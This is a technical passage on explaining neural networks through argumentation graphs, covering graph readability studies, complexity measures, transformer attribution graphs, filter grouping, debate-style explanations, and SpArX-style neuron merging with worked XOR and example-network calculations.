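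The last difficulty, raised by Gould and Toni, is that hidden units have no names. This can make even a very small graph useless. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model writes arguments for and against a claim. Its graph for the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030 has seven arguments, three attacks and three supports, the same as the tree for the example network. Anyone can read the Ukraine graph because every node is a sentence, but nobody can tell from the network's tree what $h_1$ and $h_2$ detect. The comparison doesn't show that *ArgLLM-App* explains its language model better, because its graph records what the model wrote, not how its hidden units worked.

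### What experiments on reading graphs have found

Visualisation researchers have studied how people read drawings of nodes and lines, but not argument graphs. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of such experiments, found that few of them directly address the limits of these drawings.

One that did was by Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*. They gave 22 people with a background in computer science 42 graphs each, with 25 to 175 nodes, and asked for the length of the shortest path between two marked nodes. Participants were wrong or unsure more than half the time once a graph reached the following size:

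| Edges per node | Nodes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 6 | 50 |

On graphs with 75 or more nodes and six edges per node, people did no better than chance. Their brain activity and pupil size rose as the task got harder and then fell, probably because they had given up.

By this standard, the full COMPAS network, with 67 nodes and seven edges per node, is already too dense. The comparison is loose, though, because Yoghourdjian and colleagues used graphs without layers and did not let people highlight anything. They also asked people to find a shortest path, whereas the reader of an argument graph wants to know which routes mattered. In a fully connected network, every route from an input to the output has the same length.

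A second experiment used layered graphs, which look more like neural networks. Bae and Watson (2025), in *Developing and Evaluating Quilts for the Depiction of Large Layered Graphs*, report work from 2011 in which 24 students traced paths from the top layer of a graph to the bottom, and could click on nodes to mark their path. The graphs had 50, 100 or 200 nodes. With ordinary drawings of nodes and lines, the students found a path 92% of the time. The average time rose from 40 seconds at 50 nodes to 64 at 100, but only to 71 at 200.

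The two experiments' results on density seem to conflict, probably because the tasks differed. When Bae and Watson doubled the density of the links between neighbouring layers, people became faster and more accurate across the types of drawing tested. In their task, any path that met the length limits counted as correct, so extra edges created more right answers. Yoghourdjian and colleagues' participants had to find the shortest path. Reading an explanation of a prediction is more like this harder task, because the reader is looking for the reasons that mattered most and each extra edge adds a candidate to rule out.

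Bae and Watson also tested quilts, which replace the lines between two layers with a table, with a row for each unit of one layer and a column for each unit of the other. People found paths 99% of the time with quilts, and faster than with lines. The weights between two layers of an MLP already form such a table, so a quilt may suit a dense argument graph better than the usual drawing with arrows.

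### The "cognitive complexity" measure

Ayoobi and colleagues proposed a formula for how hard a graph is to understand. If hidden layer $l$ has $K_l$ clusters and there are $d$ hidden layers, the cognitive complexity is

$$\Omega = K_1 \cdot K_2 \cdots K_d.$$

They describe this as using the number of arguments as a measure, but $\Omega$ is the product of the $K_l$, and the number of hidden arguments would be their sum. The two can rank graphs differently. A graph with hidden layers of 50 clusters and 1 cluster has 51 hidden arguments and $\Omega = 50$, while a graph with two hidden layers of 8 clusters has 16 hidden arguments and $\Omega = 64$. Judged by $\Omega$, the second graph is harder to understand, although it has fewer hidden arguments.

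The product counts the routes from one input to one output, which equals the number of copies of each input in a full tree. In the network with three layers of 10 units below one output, $\Omega$ is 10 × 10 = 100, so the tree has 100 copies of each input. This would be a reasonable measure of the work needed to follow every chain of reasons, but the graphs in *SpArX* have only one argument per cluster and are not trees. The formula also leaves out the number of inputs and any edges removed to make the drawing clearer.

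*ILLC* uses the same formula and notes that researchers have long used cognitive complexity to judge how easy software is to understand. It says the product indicates "how many intermediate nodes humans need to see". Again, the sum would give that number. Before compression, one of the networks in *ILLC* has 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, which makes 2,000 hidden neurons, but $\Omega$ is 10⁴⁰.

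Neither paper tests the measure on people, and Ayoobi and colleagues leave human studies to future work. The visualisation experiments give it little support. Bae and Watson compared graphs of 5 and 15 layers with the same total number of nodes. With 50 nodes, a 5-layer graph averages 10 nodes per layer, so the product over its three middle layers is about 1,000. Spreading the nodes over 15 layers raises the product to about six million. If $\Omega$ measured difficulty, people should have done much worse with 15 layers. But with drawings of nodes and lines, they were faster, and their accuracy rose from 89% to 95% across all graph sizes. Bae and Watson think narrower layers helped by making the lines more vertical.

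The result doesn't refute the measure for every purpose, since finding one path is easier than weighing them all. More layers had little effect on times at 100 nodes, and they made quilts harder to use. But a plain node count has better evidence. In Yoghourdjian and colleagues' experiment, the number of nodes correlated strongly (0.71) with how difficult people said the task was. A report should also give the number of edges, since a graph with 50 nodes was readable at two edges per node and mostly unreadable at six.

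### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are much larger than VGG16 and harder to translate into argumentation graphs. They split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and compute a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at every layer. An operation called attention determines how much each token's hidden state draws on those of earlier tokens. These amounts depend on the text, so two tokens have no fixed weight between them that could become an edge.

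*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) avoids both problems by treating a whole hidden state as one argument. The method explains a language model's judgement that a statement is true or false. It uses only the last token of the statement and the tokens of the short prompt that follows, since by then the model has processed the whole statement. It also leaves out the last layer, so $N$ tokens and $L$ layers give $N \times (L-1)$ arguments. LLaMA-13B, one of the models the paper tests, has 40 layers, so eight tokens would give 312 arguments. Each hidden state in this model contains 5,120 numbers, so treating every number as a separate argument would give about 1.6 million.

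Chen and colleagues determine which side a hidden state is on by applying the step that normally turns the last hidden state into a next-word prediction and comparing the scores for "True" and "False". The result, weighted by the token's importance, becomes a base score between −1 and 1. A connection between two arguments counts as support if they are on the same side and as an attack if they are on opposite sides. A new semantics then adds up the strengths from below and adjusts each base score.

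The final strengths gave the same answer as LLaMA-13B in up to 97% of cases. Despite this good agreement, the graph is a simplified stand-in for the model, not an exact translation. An attack in this graph means that two hidden states lean towards different answers, whereas in an exact translation it would mean that one lowered the other. Chen and colleagues don't expect anyone to read hundreds of nodes and arrows, so they display the arguments as a grid of coloured cells and feed summary figures, such as the number of chains of disagreement, into a classifier that detects false answers.

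*Latent Debate* appears to be the first paper to build an argument graph from the hidden states of a language model. No published graph seems to give a transformer's individual neurons their own arguments.

In 2025, researchers who study the internals of language models began drawing a similar kind of diagram, the attribution graph. Its nodes are mostly features, which are patterns of activity that a second network has learned to pick out of the hidden states. An attribution graph covers one text and needs only the features active on it, much as the COMPAS tree needs only the inputs that are 1, but it can still be large. If 50 features were active for each of 10 tokens in each of 30 layers, the graph would have 15,000 nodes and up to about 60 million edges, counting only edges that run to a later layer and never to an earlier token. These graphs therefore need pruning too, and the basic method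 is again to keep the nodes and edges with the largest effect on the output. The main advantage of an attribution graph is that its nodes are easier to name, because a feature is meant to stand for one recognisable thing, while a neuron often responds to several. However, the names are not always reliable. Researchers often choose them by looking at the examples that activate a feature most, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that such explanations can be illusory if the examples are not diverse enough. The word clouds that Albini and colleagues use to illustrate their text filters carry the same risk, since they come from the training phrases that activate each filter most.

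## Showing only part of the graph: selecting and grouping filters

Few people would read a graph of 73 arguments, and nobody could read one with over a million. The last step in making a DAX is therefore to decide how much of the graph to show and how to show it. Albini and colleagues kept the strongest arguments, gave each filter a readable label and let users click for more detail.

### What the user sees

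For the text classifier, the display shows only the three strongest supporters and the three strongest attackers, so at most 6 of the 20 filters appear. Each filter's label is a word cloud of the training-text phrases that activate it most. Phrases that activate the filter in more texts appear larger.

For VGG16, the display shows only the 8 strongest of the 512 filters and labels each with an artificial image. A program makes this image by repeatedly changing pixels to raise the filter's activation, with penalties for extreme values and for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In the graph for a photograph of an electric guitar, one label seemed to show guitar strings. The program did not converge on an image for some filters, so Albini and colleagues restarted it several times with new settings. Set-up, including making the labels, took up to 2 hours 35 minutes, but the labels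 are reusable, and each explanation then took about 4 seconds.

A filter's label shows what generally activates it, which may not be what activated it on the current input. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, found neurons in the image classifier GoogLeNet that respond to a mixture of things, such as cats and cars. A label that shows only a cat would be misleading if a car had activated the neuron. Clicking on a filter helps because it highlights the words or pixels in the input that support the filter.

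The colours of the words change meaning when the user clicks on a filter. Before the click, a green word supports the prediction overall and a red word attacks it. After the click, the colours show each word's effect on that filter. If the inputs of the example network were words, $x_1$ would be green at first, because its total relevance is 5.848. It would turn red when the user clicked on $h_2$, which it attacks. In the image display, support arrows are green, but the pixels that support a filter most strongly are red.

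### What a selection hides

In the example network with a linear output, a display limited to the strongest argument, $h_1$, would show a support of 2.193 for an output of 0.731. Both numbers would be correct, but the display would hide the attack of 1.462 from $h_2$, so the reader couldn't tell why the output is only a third of the support.

Hiding $h_2$ also distorts how relevant the inputs appear. Through $h_1$ alone, $x_1$ has a relevance of 4.386 and $x_2$ has −2.193, so $x_1$ seems to matter twice as much. In the whole graph, their relevances are 5.848 and −5.117, which are close in magnitude.

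Taking three arguments from each side, as the text display does, would bring $h_2$ back. But showing equal numbers can also mislead, because a prediction with 17 supporting filters and 3 attacking ones gets the same layout as one with 10 of each.

A simple remedy is to print the total support and total attack left out. The display of $h_1$ would then include the note "not shown: support 0, attack 1.462", and readers could check that all support minus all attack equals the output. Both totals are necessary, because a hidden support of 5 and a hidden attack of 5 would net to zero. Each displayed filter needs a similar note about its hidden words or pixels. For VGG16, one would have to calculate the attack separately, because the graph leaves out attackers from the start.

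A filter can also fix the share of relevance to keep and let the number of arguments vary. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) offers this as one way to prune relevance graphs of language models. The method keeps a set fraction of the relevance between each pair of layers, then removes whatever is no longer connected to the output. In the example, $h_1$ accounts for 60% of the absolute relevance at the output (2.193 of 3.655), so a rule that kept 80% would also include $h_2$.

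Some researchers who simplify attribution graphs report how much their diagrams cover. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, continues "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". An existing hand-made diagram puts 21 features into five named groups, and only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through them. Birardi and Paulo's automatic method puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, which raises the figure to 53%. Without these figures, a reader might assume that the five groups were the whole mechanism.

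Their experiments also give a reason not to select features by strength alone. They took prompts about cities in the 49 other states and tried to make the model answer "Austin" by suppressing features for the original state and amplifying features for Texas. This worked for 40 states with their automatic groups and for 38 when the Texas features came from the hand-made picture. It worked for at most 6 when they chose features only for their large influence on the output, even with about 100 features at a time. The most influential features were not the ones that best captured how the model found the capital, although all the prompts followed one template and changing an answer is a different task from explaining it.

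### Grouping by filter or by what is active together

Grouping shrinks a graph without dropping anything outright. A DAX of VGG16 adds up each filter's neurons over all 196 positions in the last convolutional layer. Olah and colleagues instead group neurons that are active together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. They write the layer's activations as a table $A$ with one row per position $p$ and one column per filter $f$, and approximate it with $k$ groups:

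$$A_{pf} \approx \sum_{g=1}^{k} S_{pg}\,C_{gf}$$

Here $C_{gf}$ is the weight of filter $f$ in group $g$, and $S_{pg}$ is how strongly the group is present at position $p$. No number in $S$ or $C$ may be negative. Suppose a tiny network with three filters looks at a barbell in front of a wall:

| Position | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left plate | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Right plate | 2 | 1 | 0 |
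| Wall | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. The plate group has filter weights (2, 1, 0) and a strength of 2 on the left plate and 1 on the right. The wall group has filter weights (0, 1, 1) and a strength of 3 on the wall.

Suppose that each unit of activation on a plate adds 1 to the score for "barbell" and each unit on the wall subtracts 1. Grouped by filter, the contributions are 6, 0 and −3. Grouped by factorisation, they are 9 for the plates and −6 for the wall. Both add up to 3, but filter 2 disappears from the filter graph because its effects on the plates and the wall cancel. Total support and attack are 6 and 3 in the filter graph but 9 and 6 in the factorisation graph, so a note about what a display leaves out applies only to the grouping used in that display.

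Factorisation has its own drawbacks. It is only approximate for real images, because six groups replace the layer's 100,352 activations with 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers. The groups also fit only one image, so every new image needs new groups and new labels, whereas a filter keeps its label. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) avoids this second problem in language models by factorising the activations from a large text together, which gives groups of neurons that apply throughout the text.

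A group can also mix supporters and attackers, because this kind of factorisation uses only activations, not the class. Olah and colleagues' notebook for Lucid, a library for visualising networks, divides a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups. One contributes 3.75 to "Labrador retriever" and −0.51 to "tiger cat", and another contributes negatively to both. These are net figures, so they don't show whether a group mixes supporters and attackers.

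The members of a group often don't all affect the output in the same way. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped neurons of the language model Llama 3.1 8B that were active on questions about state capitals. With k-means, a standard clustering method, and 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on all the answers considered. The paper's own method, which groups two neurons only if they respond to similar inputs and have similar effects on the output, reduced this figure to 0.1%. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) has a language model do the grouping, with instructions to separate features that suppress a word from those that promote it and to leave weakly related features ungrouped. An argument graph should likewise keep supporters and attackers in separate groups, since mixing them hides the conflict the graph is meant to show. Olah and colleagues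 point to one way to do this, by factorising the contributions to the class instead of the activations.

### Three photographs, grouped both ways

Sukpanichnant and colleagues compared the two groupings on VGG16's last convolutional layer, using photographs of a police van, a barbell and a baby in a diaper. For both groupings, they used LRP to explain each photograph's highest-scoring class. They adapted Argflow to group by filter and the Lucid notebook to group by factorisation, replacing the notebook's gradient-based scores with LRP relevance.

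| Photograph | Grouped by filter | Grouped by factorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Police van | Mostly the background and the van's red stripe, with the siren light among the top six factors | Mostly the background and the red stripe, without the siren light |
| Barbell | The plates count for more than the background, and one weak attacker also lies on the plates | The background counts for more than the plates |
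| Diaper | The baby supports the class and the diaper attacks it | The background and the diaper count most, and the baby counts for less |

These disagreements can arise even if neither grouping is wrong, because LRP gives the layer the same total relevance in both cases and the groupings divide it differently. For the barbell, the background may have activated many filters weakly. Each of those filters would then rank below the filters for the plates, but a group that combined them could rank above. For the van, a few groups that must cover the whole photograph may not include one for a small siren light. Sukpanichnant and colleagues did not test these explanations. A first check would be to print the relevance left out of each display. A large omitted total for the background would support the explanation for the barbell.

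The plates both support and attack "barbell" because the arguments in the graph are filters, not objects. The two filters may detect different things in the same place. For instance, one could count against "barbell" because it responds to something more typical of dumbbells, which have their own ImageNet class. The conflict may instead come from the relevance rule, which can give a neuron's inputs the wrong sign. Sukpanichnant and colleagues say only that, if the explanation is faithful, the network may be inconsistent. Factorisation would tend to hide such a conflict because it groups filters that are active in the same place and shows their net effect.

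The diaper photograph shows how hard it is to judge such pictures by eye. Sukpanichnant and colleagues first write that both methods point to things other than the diaper, but then say that factorisation points to the background and the diaper. They give no measure of how much a highlighted area overlaps an object, so a reader can't tell which description is right.

The three photographs show that the grouping can change an explanation even when the network, the image and the relevance rule stay the same, although some of the contrast could come from differences in how the two programs draw their results. The experiment can't show how often the groupings disagree or which is more faithful. Testing faithfulness would require changing the network or the image, for example by switching off the filter that attacks "barbell" and checking whether the score rises.

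### Revealing the arguments one at a time

Instead of choosing a fixed part of the graph, a program can reveal it in steps. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026) models a dialogue as a chain of graphs, and calls it an expansion chain if each step only adds arguments. In the exact translation of the example network, with a logistic output, the order of the steps matters:

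| Order | Output alone | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ first | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.675 |
| $h_2$ first | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.675 |

The order of the arguments does not change the final strength, but a user who stopped after one step would believe the network was confident in the class or confident against it, depending on which argument came first.

One safeguard is to have two opponents take turns choosing which arguments to show. *AI safety via debate* (2018) tried this with images of handwritten digits. Two agents each name a digit, then take turns revealing one pixel to a judge, a neural network that receives no other part of the image. The agents can't lie about a pixel, but a dishonest agent can choose pixels that mislead the judge, just as showing only $h_1$ is misleading even though its number is correct. In a debate about the example network, the opponent would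 respond to $h_1$ by revealing $h_2$.

*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a debate between two agents as the explanation. One agent argues for the predicted class and the other for the runner-up. They take turns adding one argument at a time, and both get the same number of turns.

The arguments are patterns that Kori and colleagues extract from the classifier's hidden features, with a separate set for each class. They also train a stand-in classifier to imitate the original using these patterns. Each agent is a small recurrent network, trained by reinforcement learning to choose patterns that raise its confidence in its own side. When one agent adds a pattern, the other counts it as a support if the pattern raises its own confidence in the prediction, and as an attack if the pattern lowers it. The agents can therefore disagree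 about whether a pattern supports or attacks the prediction. The debate ends when they agree about the prediction or when new arguments become too similar to earlier ones.

Every pattern supports or attacks the prediction directly, so the debate, like LIME's list of scores, has no intermediate level. The user can see the order in which the evidence came up, but not how one hidden unit affected another.

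Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces with two older classifiers, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. They tested each classifier after normal training, after training with 10% of the labels switched at random, and with random weights. They measured faithfulness mainly by how often the stand-in, given only the debate, picked the same class as the original. For the normally trained DenseNet-121, the stand-in matched the original on 99% of animal faces and 96% of human faces, while the best of the existing methods they compared reached 70% and 74%. The comparison is uneven, though, because they had trained the stand-in to imitate the classifier.

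Another of their results casts doubt on how faithful the stand-in is. With switched labels and human faces, it classified 91% of the test images correctly when it used the full set of patterns, while DenseNet-121 classified only 61% correctly. If both figures refer to the same images, the two classifiers disagreed on at least 30% of them. Kori and colleagues treat the stand-in's accuracy as a sign of faithfulness, but a faithful stand-in should also repeat the original's mistakes.

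The agents often failed to agree. For the normally trained DenseNet-121, they agreed on 24% of animal faces and 42% of human faces, so most debates ended because the arguments had become repetitive. In two of the four combinations of classifier and dataset, the agents agreed more often about the random classifier than about the normally trained one, although Kori and colleagues conclude that agents agree less about a random classifier.

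Kori and colleagues did not test the debates on people. A useful experiment would show some readers the debate turn by turn and others the same arguments all at once, then ask both groups to predict how the classifier would respond to an altered photograph.

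## Merging neurons that behave alike

The displays described so far shrink an argument graph after it is built, whereas SpArX shrinks the network by merging neurons before translating it into a graph. The graph describes the smaller network in full, so only the merging loses information.

### Clusters, sums and averages

Ayoobi and colleagues start with a dataset $\Delta$, such as the training data, and record the activation $a_i(x)$ of every hidden neuron $i$ on every example $x$. The distance between two neurons in the same layer is

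$$\delta(i,j) = \sqrt{\sum_{x\in\Delta}\big(a_i(x)-a_j(x)\big)^2}.$$

Two neurons that respond identically to every example have a distance of 0, whatever their weights. K-means clustering then divides the neurons in each hidden layer into a chosen number of clusters, while input and output neurons stay separate. Finding the best division is intractable in many cases, so K-means finds a good one that may not be the best. It usually starts from random guesses, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same network.

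Each cluster becomes a single neuron. If $C$ is a cluster and $D$ is a cluster in the next layer, the new bias and weight are

$$b_C = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} b_i, \qquad w_{CD} = \sum_{i\in C}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j\in D} w_{ij}.$$

The second formula sums weights over the neurons that send a signal and averages them over the neurons that receive it. Suppose three neurons with an activation of 0.5 feed the same neuron with weights 1, 2 and 4, contributing 3.5 in total. The neuron that replaces them also has an activation of 0.5, so its weight must be the sum, 7, to contribute as much. If one neuron instead feeds three others with weights 1, 2 and 4, the neuron that replaces those three should respond like a typical member of the group, so its incoming weight is the average, 2.33. Ayoobi and colleagues choose averages because the average of several numbers is the value with the smallest total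 squared distance from them.

How much does merging change the signal to the next layer? Let $w_i$ be the weights from a cluster's members to some later neuron, and suppose the merged neuron's activation is the average $\bar a$ of its members' activations. The members used to contribute $\sum_i w_i a_i$, and the merged neuron contributes $\bar a\sum_i w_i$. The difference is

$$\sum_{i\in C}(w_i-\bar w)(a_i-\bar a).$$

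This is zero if either all the activations or all the weights are equal. Merging causes the largest error when the neurons that respond more strongly than the rest of their cluster also have unusually large or small outgoing weights. K-means can't take this into account because its distance measure doesn't include outgoing weights.

ReLU adds a second source of error, because the merged neuron's activation may not be the average of its members' activations. Averaging the incoming weights and biases averages the neurons' sums before ReLU is applied. If one neuron has a sum of 0.2 and another has a sum of −5, their activations are similar, at 0.2 and 0, but their average sum is −2.4, so the merged neuron's activation is 0 instead of 0.1. The distance doesn't reveal this problem, because a neuron has an activation of 0 whether its sum is just below zero or far below it. For the same incoming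 activations, a merged ReLU neuron is never more active than the average of its members, so this kind of error is always an underestimate.

### Four neurons that compute XOR

Ayoobi and colleagues illustrate the method with a network trained on XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Call the inputs $p$ and $q$ and the four hidden neurons $u_1$ to $u_4$. Their activations are:

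| $p$ | $q$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | $u_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance is 0.1 between $u_1$ and $u_3$ and 0.8 between $u_2$ and $u_4$. Every other pair is more than 2.2 apart, so K-means with two clusters puts $u_1$ and $u_3$ in one cluster ($A$) and $u_2$ and $u_4$ in the other ($B$).

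Many sets of weights would produce these activations. A simple one has ReLU hidden neurons, a linear output and no biases:

| Neuron | Weight from $p$ | Weight from $q$ | Weight to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | −1.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| $u_3$ | −1.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| **$A$ (merged)** | −1.75 | 1.75 | 0.6 |
| $u_2$ | 2.3 | −2.3 | 0.4 |
| $u_4$ | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| **$B$ (merged)** | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0.5 |

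When only $q$ is 1, the original output is 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.05, and the merged network gives 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05. The match is exact because $u_1$ and $u_3$ have the same outgoing weight. When only $p$ is 1, the output falls from 1.07 to 0.95, because $u_2$ has the higher activation and the larger outgoing weight. For the other two inputs, both networks give 0.

The graph shrinks from 7 arguments and 12 edges to 5 arguments and 6 edges. In the new graph, $q$ supports cluster $A$ and $p$ attacks it, while $p$ supports cluster $B$ and $q$ attacks it. Both clusters support the output. A reader can tell from this graph alone that the network detects one input without the other.

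Ayoobi and colleagues also display each cluster as a word cloud of its most relevant inputs, with supporters in green, attackers in red and larger type for larger weights. In deeper layers, a cluster's cloud contains the clouds of the clusters below it. For XOR, the colours alone don't show which rule the network has learned, although Ayoobi and colleagues write that the clouds give full insight into it. If the weight from $p$ to $A$ were −0.5 instead of −1.75, $p$ would still be red and $q$ still green, but $A$ would have an activation of 1.25 when both inputs are 1, and the network would no longer compute XOR. A reader might guess at the difference from the type size but would need the actual weights to be sure.

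### Measuring what merging changes

SpArX comes with two measures of error, both of which compare the original network $M$ with the merged network $\mu$. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between their outputs:

$$\sum_{x\in\Delta}\ \sum_{o\,\in\,\text{outputs}}\big(a^M_o(x)-a^\mu_o(x)\big)^2$$

Structural unfaithfulness also compares every hidden neuron with the cluster that replaced it:

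$$\sum_{x\in\Delta}\ \sum_{\text{clusters }C}\ \sum_{i\in C}\big(a^M_i(x)-a^\mu_C(x)\big)^2$$

Here each output neuron forms its own cluster. For local explanations, both measures weight each example $x'$ by $\pi_{x',x} = \exp(-D(x',x)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the input $x$ being explained and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME uses the same weighting.

With the weights above, the XOR network has an input-output unfaithfulness of 0.12² = 0.014. Its structural unfaithfulness is 0.339, and nearly all of it comes from $u_2$ and $u_4$, whose activations of 2.3 and 1.5 both become 1.9. If $u_2$ and $u_4$ had equal outgoing weights, the input-output unfaithfulness would drop to 0, but the structural unfaithfulness would barely change.

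A more extreme gap between the measures appears in an illustration by Peacock, Mansi and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. Their network classifies irises using hidden layers of two and three logistic neurons, and SpArX merges each layer into a single neuron. For one flower, the activations are as follows:

| Layer | Original network | Merged network |
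|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 0.83, 0.00 | 0.0142 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.02, 0.00, 1.00 | 0.0001 |
| Outputs (setosa, versicolor, virginica) | 0.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.0000, 1.0000, 1.0000 |

For this flower, input-output unfaithfulness is about 0.0001 and structural unfaithfulness about 1.67. The outputs are similar, as the caption says, but the merged hidden neurons are almost inactive. One of the original weights into the output layer is 11.91, and even a merged weight several times as large, multiplied by an activation of 0.0001, would add less than 0.01 to an output's sum. The three classes therefore keep their base scores. The graph reproduces the outputs but contains no reason for them, and a user who checked only the outputs wouldn't notice.

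### Fitting the merged network to one input

For a local explanation, SpArX keeps the same clusters and averaged biases but recalculates the weights. It generates random neighbours $x'$ of the input $x$ and sets

$$w_{CD} = \sum_{x'}\pi_{x',x}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in C}\sum_{j\in D}\frac{w_{ij}\,a^M_i(x')}{a^\mu_C(x')}.$$

The fraction is the merged weight at which the merged neuron contributes as much as its members did. It depends on the merged neuron's activation, so the calculation has to proceed layer by layer from the inputs. In the XOR network, if the only neighbour is the input itself, with $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the weight from $B$ to the output becomes 1.07/1.9 = 0.563 instead of 0.5. The merged network then gives the correct output, 1.07.

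The formula needs two corrections to be usable. As printed, it doesn't require the neighbours' weights $\pi_{x',x}$ to add up to 1. If they added up to 50, every connection would be about 50 times too strong, even if every neuron had its own cluster. The formula also divides by zero whenever the merged neuron outputs 0, which is common with ReLU. In the XOR network, $A$ outputs 0 when $p = 1$ and $q = 0$.

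Local merging can also make the outputs match even when the clusters are random. Suppose again that the only neighbour is the input itself. The merged neuron's contribution is its weight times its activation, so the activation cancels with the denominator of the weight and leaves the total of the members' original contributions. Adding these totals over all clusters gives the output neuron exactly the sum it had before, as long as no merged neuron has zero activation. With a wider neighbourhood the match is only approximate, but low input-output unfaithfulness near one input is still weak evidence that the right neurons were merged, and the structural measure is more informative.

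### When a supporter and an attacker merge

Even the structural measure can miss a serious distortion. In the example network with inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ have an activation of 0.731. Their distance on this input alone is 0, so SpArX can merge them.

| | Original network | Merged network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from $x_1$ | 2 to $h_1$, −1 to $h_2$ | 0.5 |
| Weights from $x_2$ | −2 to $h_1$, 4 to $h_2$ | 1 |
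| Hidden activations | 0.731 and 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Weights to the output | 3 from $h_1$, −2 from $h_2$ | 1 |
| Output | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Output if $x_2$ rises to 0.6 | 0.614 | 0.679 |

At this input, both measures are exactly 0. But merging has combined a support of weight 3 and an attack of weight −2 into one support of weight 1, so the graph no longer shows the conflict between the hidden neurons. The merged graph also wrongly shows $x_2$ supporting a cluster that supports the output, when $x_2$ lowers the output in the original network. In the last row, a small increase in $x_2$ moves the two networks' outputs in opposite directions.

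Clustering over a varied dataset would normally keep these neurons apart. If $\Delta$ consists of the four inputs in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, the distance between $h_1$ and $h_2$ is 1.15. SpArX's local explanations are also protected, since they reuse the clusters from the whole dataset. But this protection requires enough clusters. K-means assigns every neuron to a cluster, so with only a few clusters per layer it will merge neurons that behave quite differently.

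A more direct safeguard, as with grouped filters, is to keep supporters and attackers in separate clusters. This is easy with one output. With several classes, the same neuron can support one and attack another, so the method would need either different clusters for each class or a distance that includes outgoing weights as well as activations. Both options would produce more clusters. The problem is also consistent with Peacock and colleagues' finding that merging preserves attribution scores much better for arguments than for edges.

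SpArX measures its error but offers no guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges neurons differently and proves a guarantee for its explanations, which are sets of input features. A set is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when those features are fixed and the others vary within a given radius. Any set that is sufficient for the merged network is also sufficient for the original. This is because the merged layers use sets of possible values wide enough to contain the original network's values, whereas SpArX replaces those values with a single average. A set that is not sufficient for the merged network might still be sufficient for the original. The guarantee covers only the inputs and the prediction, not what the hidden neurons do, so it would not stop $h_1$ and $h_2$ from being merged.

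### The experiments with SpArX

Ayoobi and colleagues tested SpArX on four standard tabular datasets: Iris, breast cancer diagnosis, COMPAS and forest cover types. They compared it with LIME and with HAP, a method for pruning networks. They conclude that SpArX can give more faithful explanations than existing approaches while also showing more of the network's reasoning.

Both comparisons give SpArX some advantage. Pruning methods aim to make a network smaller and faster, and Ayoobi and colleagues note that they are not designed to preserve its mechanics. LIME has no access to the weights and has to approximate the network with a linear model, whereas SpArX starts from the weights and keeps a non-linear network. A small neural network with recalculated weights should match the original's outputs more closely than a short list of coefficients does. Still, the comparison with LIME shows that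 a user who has access to the weights but chooses LIME gets an explanation that matches the network's outputs less closely.

The smaller of the two COMPAS graphs has a compression of 85%, which means that merging removed 85% of the hidden neurons. Each remaining hidden argument represents almost seven neurons on average, so whether supporters and attackers have been merged matters in practice. Readers can't tell from a drawing of the merged graph, but they could from a list of each cluster's original outgoing weights.

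### Merging one layer at a time

SpArX clusters the neurons in each layer by their activations in the original network. But merging one layer slightly changes the inputs to the layers above it, so errors can build up with depth. *ILLC* addresses this by merging one layer at a time. It merges the first hidden layer, runs the data through the partly merged network, clusters the second layer by the new activations, and continues in this way up to the output.

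The averaging formulas stay the same. According to the published algorithm, the recalculated activations affect only which neurons are merged, so the method doesn't adjust any weights to compensate for earlier errors. For a network with a single hidden layer, the method is identical to SpArX.

The experiments used the breast cancer data, which has 569 samples with 30 features each, and networks with 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers. At 80% compression, the results for global explanations were as follows (lower is better):

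| Hidden layers × neurons | Input-output, SpArX | Input-output, ILLC | Structural, SpArX | Structural, ILLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.5021 | 0.4843 |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.3335 | 0.3327 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 10 × 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.3122 | 0.2968 |
| 10 × 500 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.1224 | 0.1110 |
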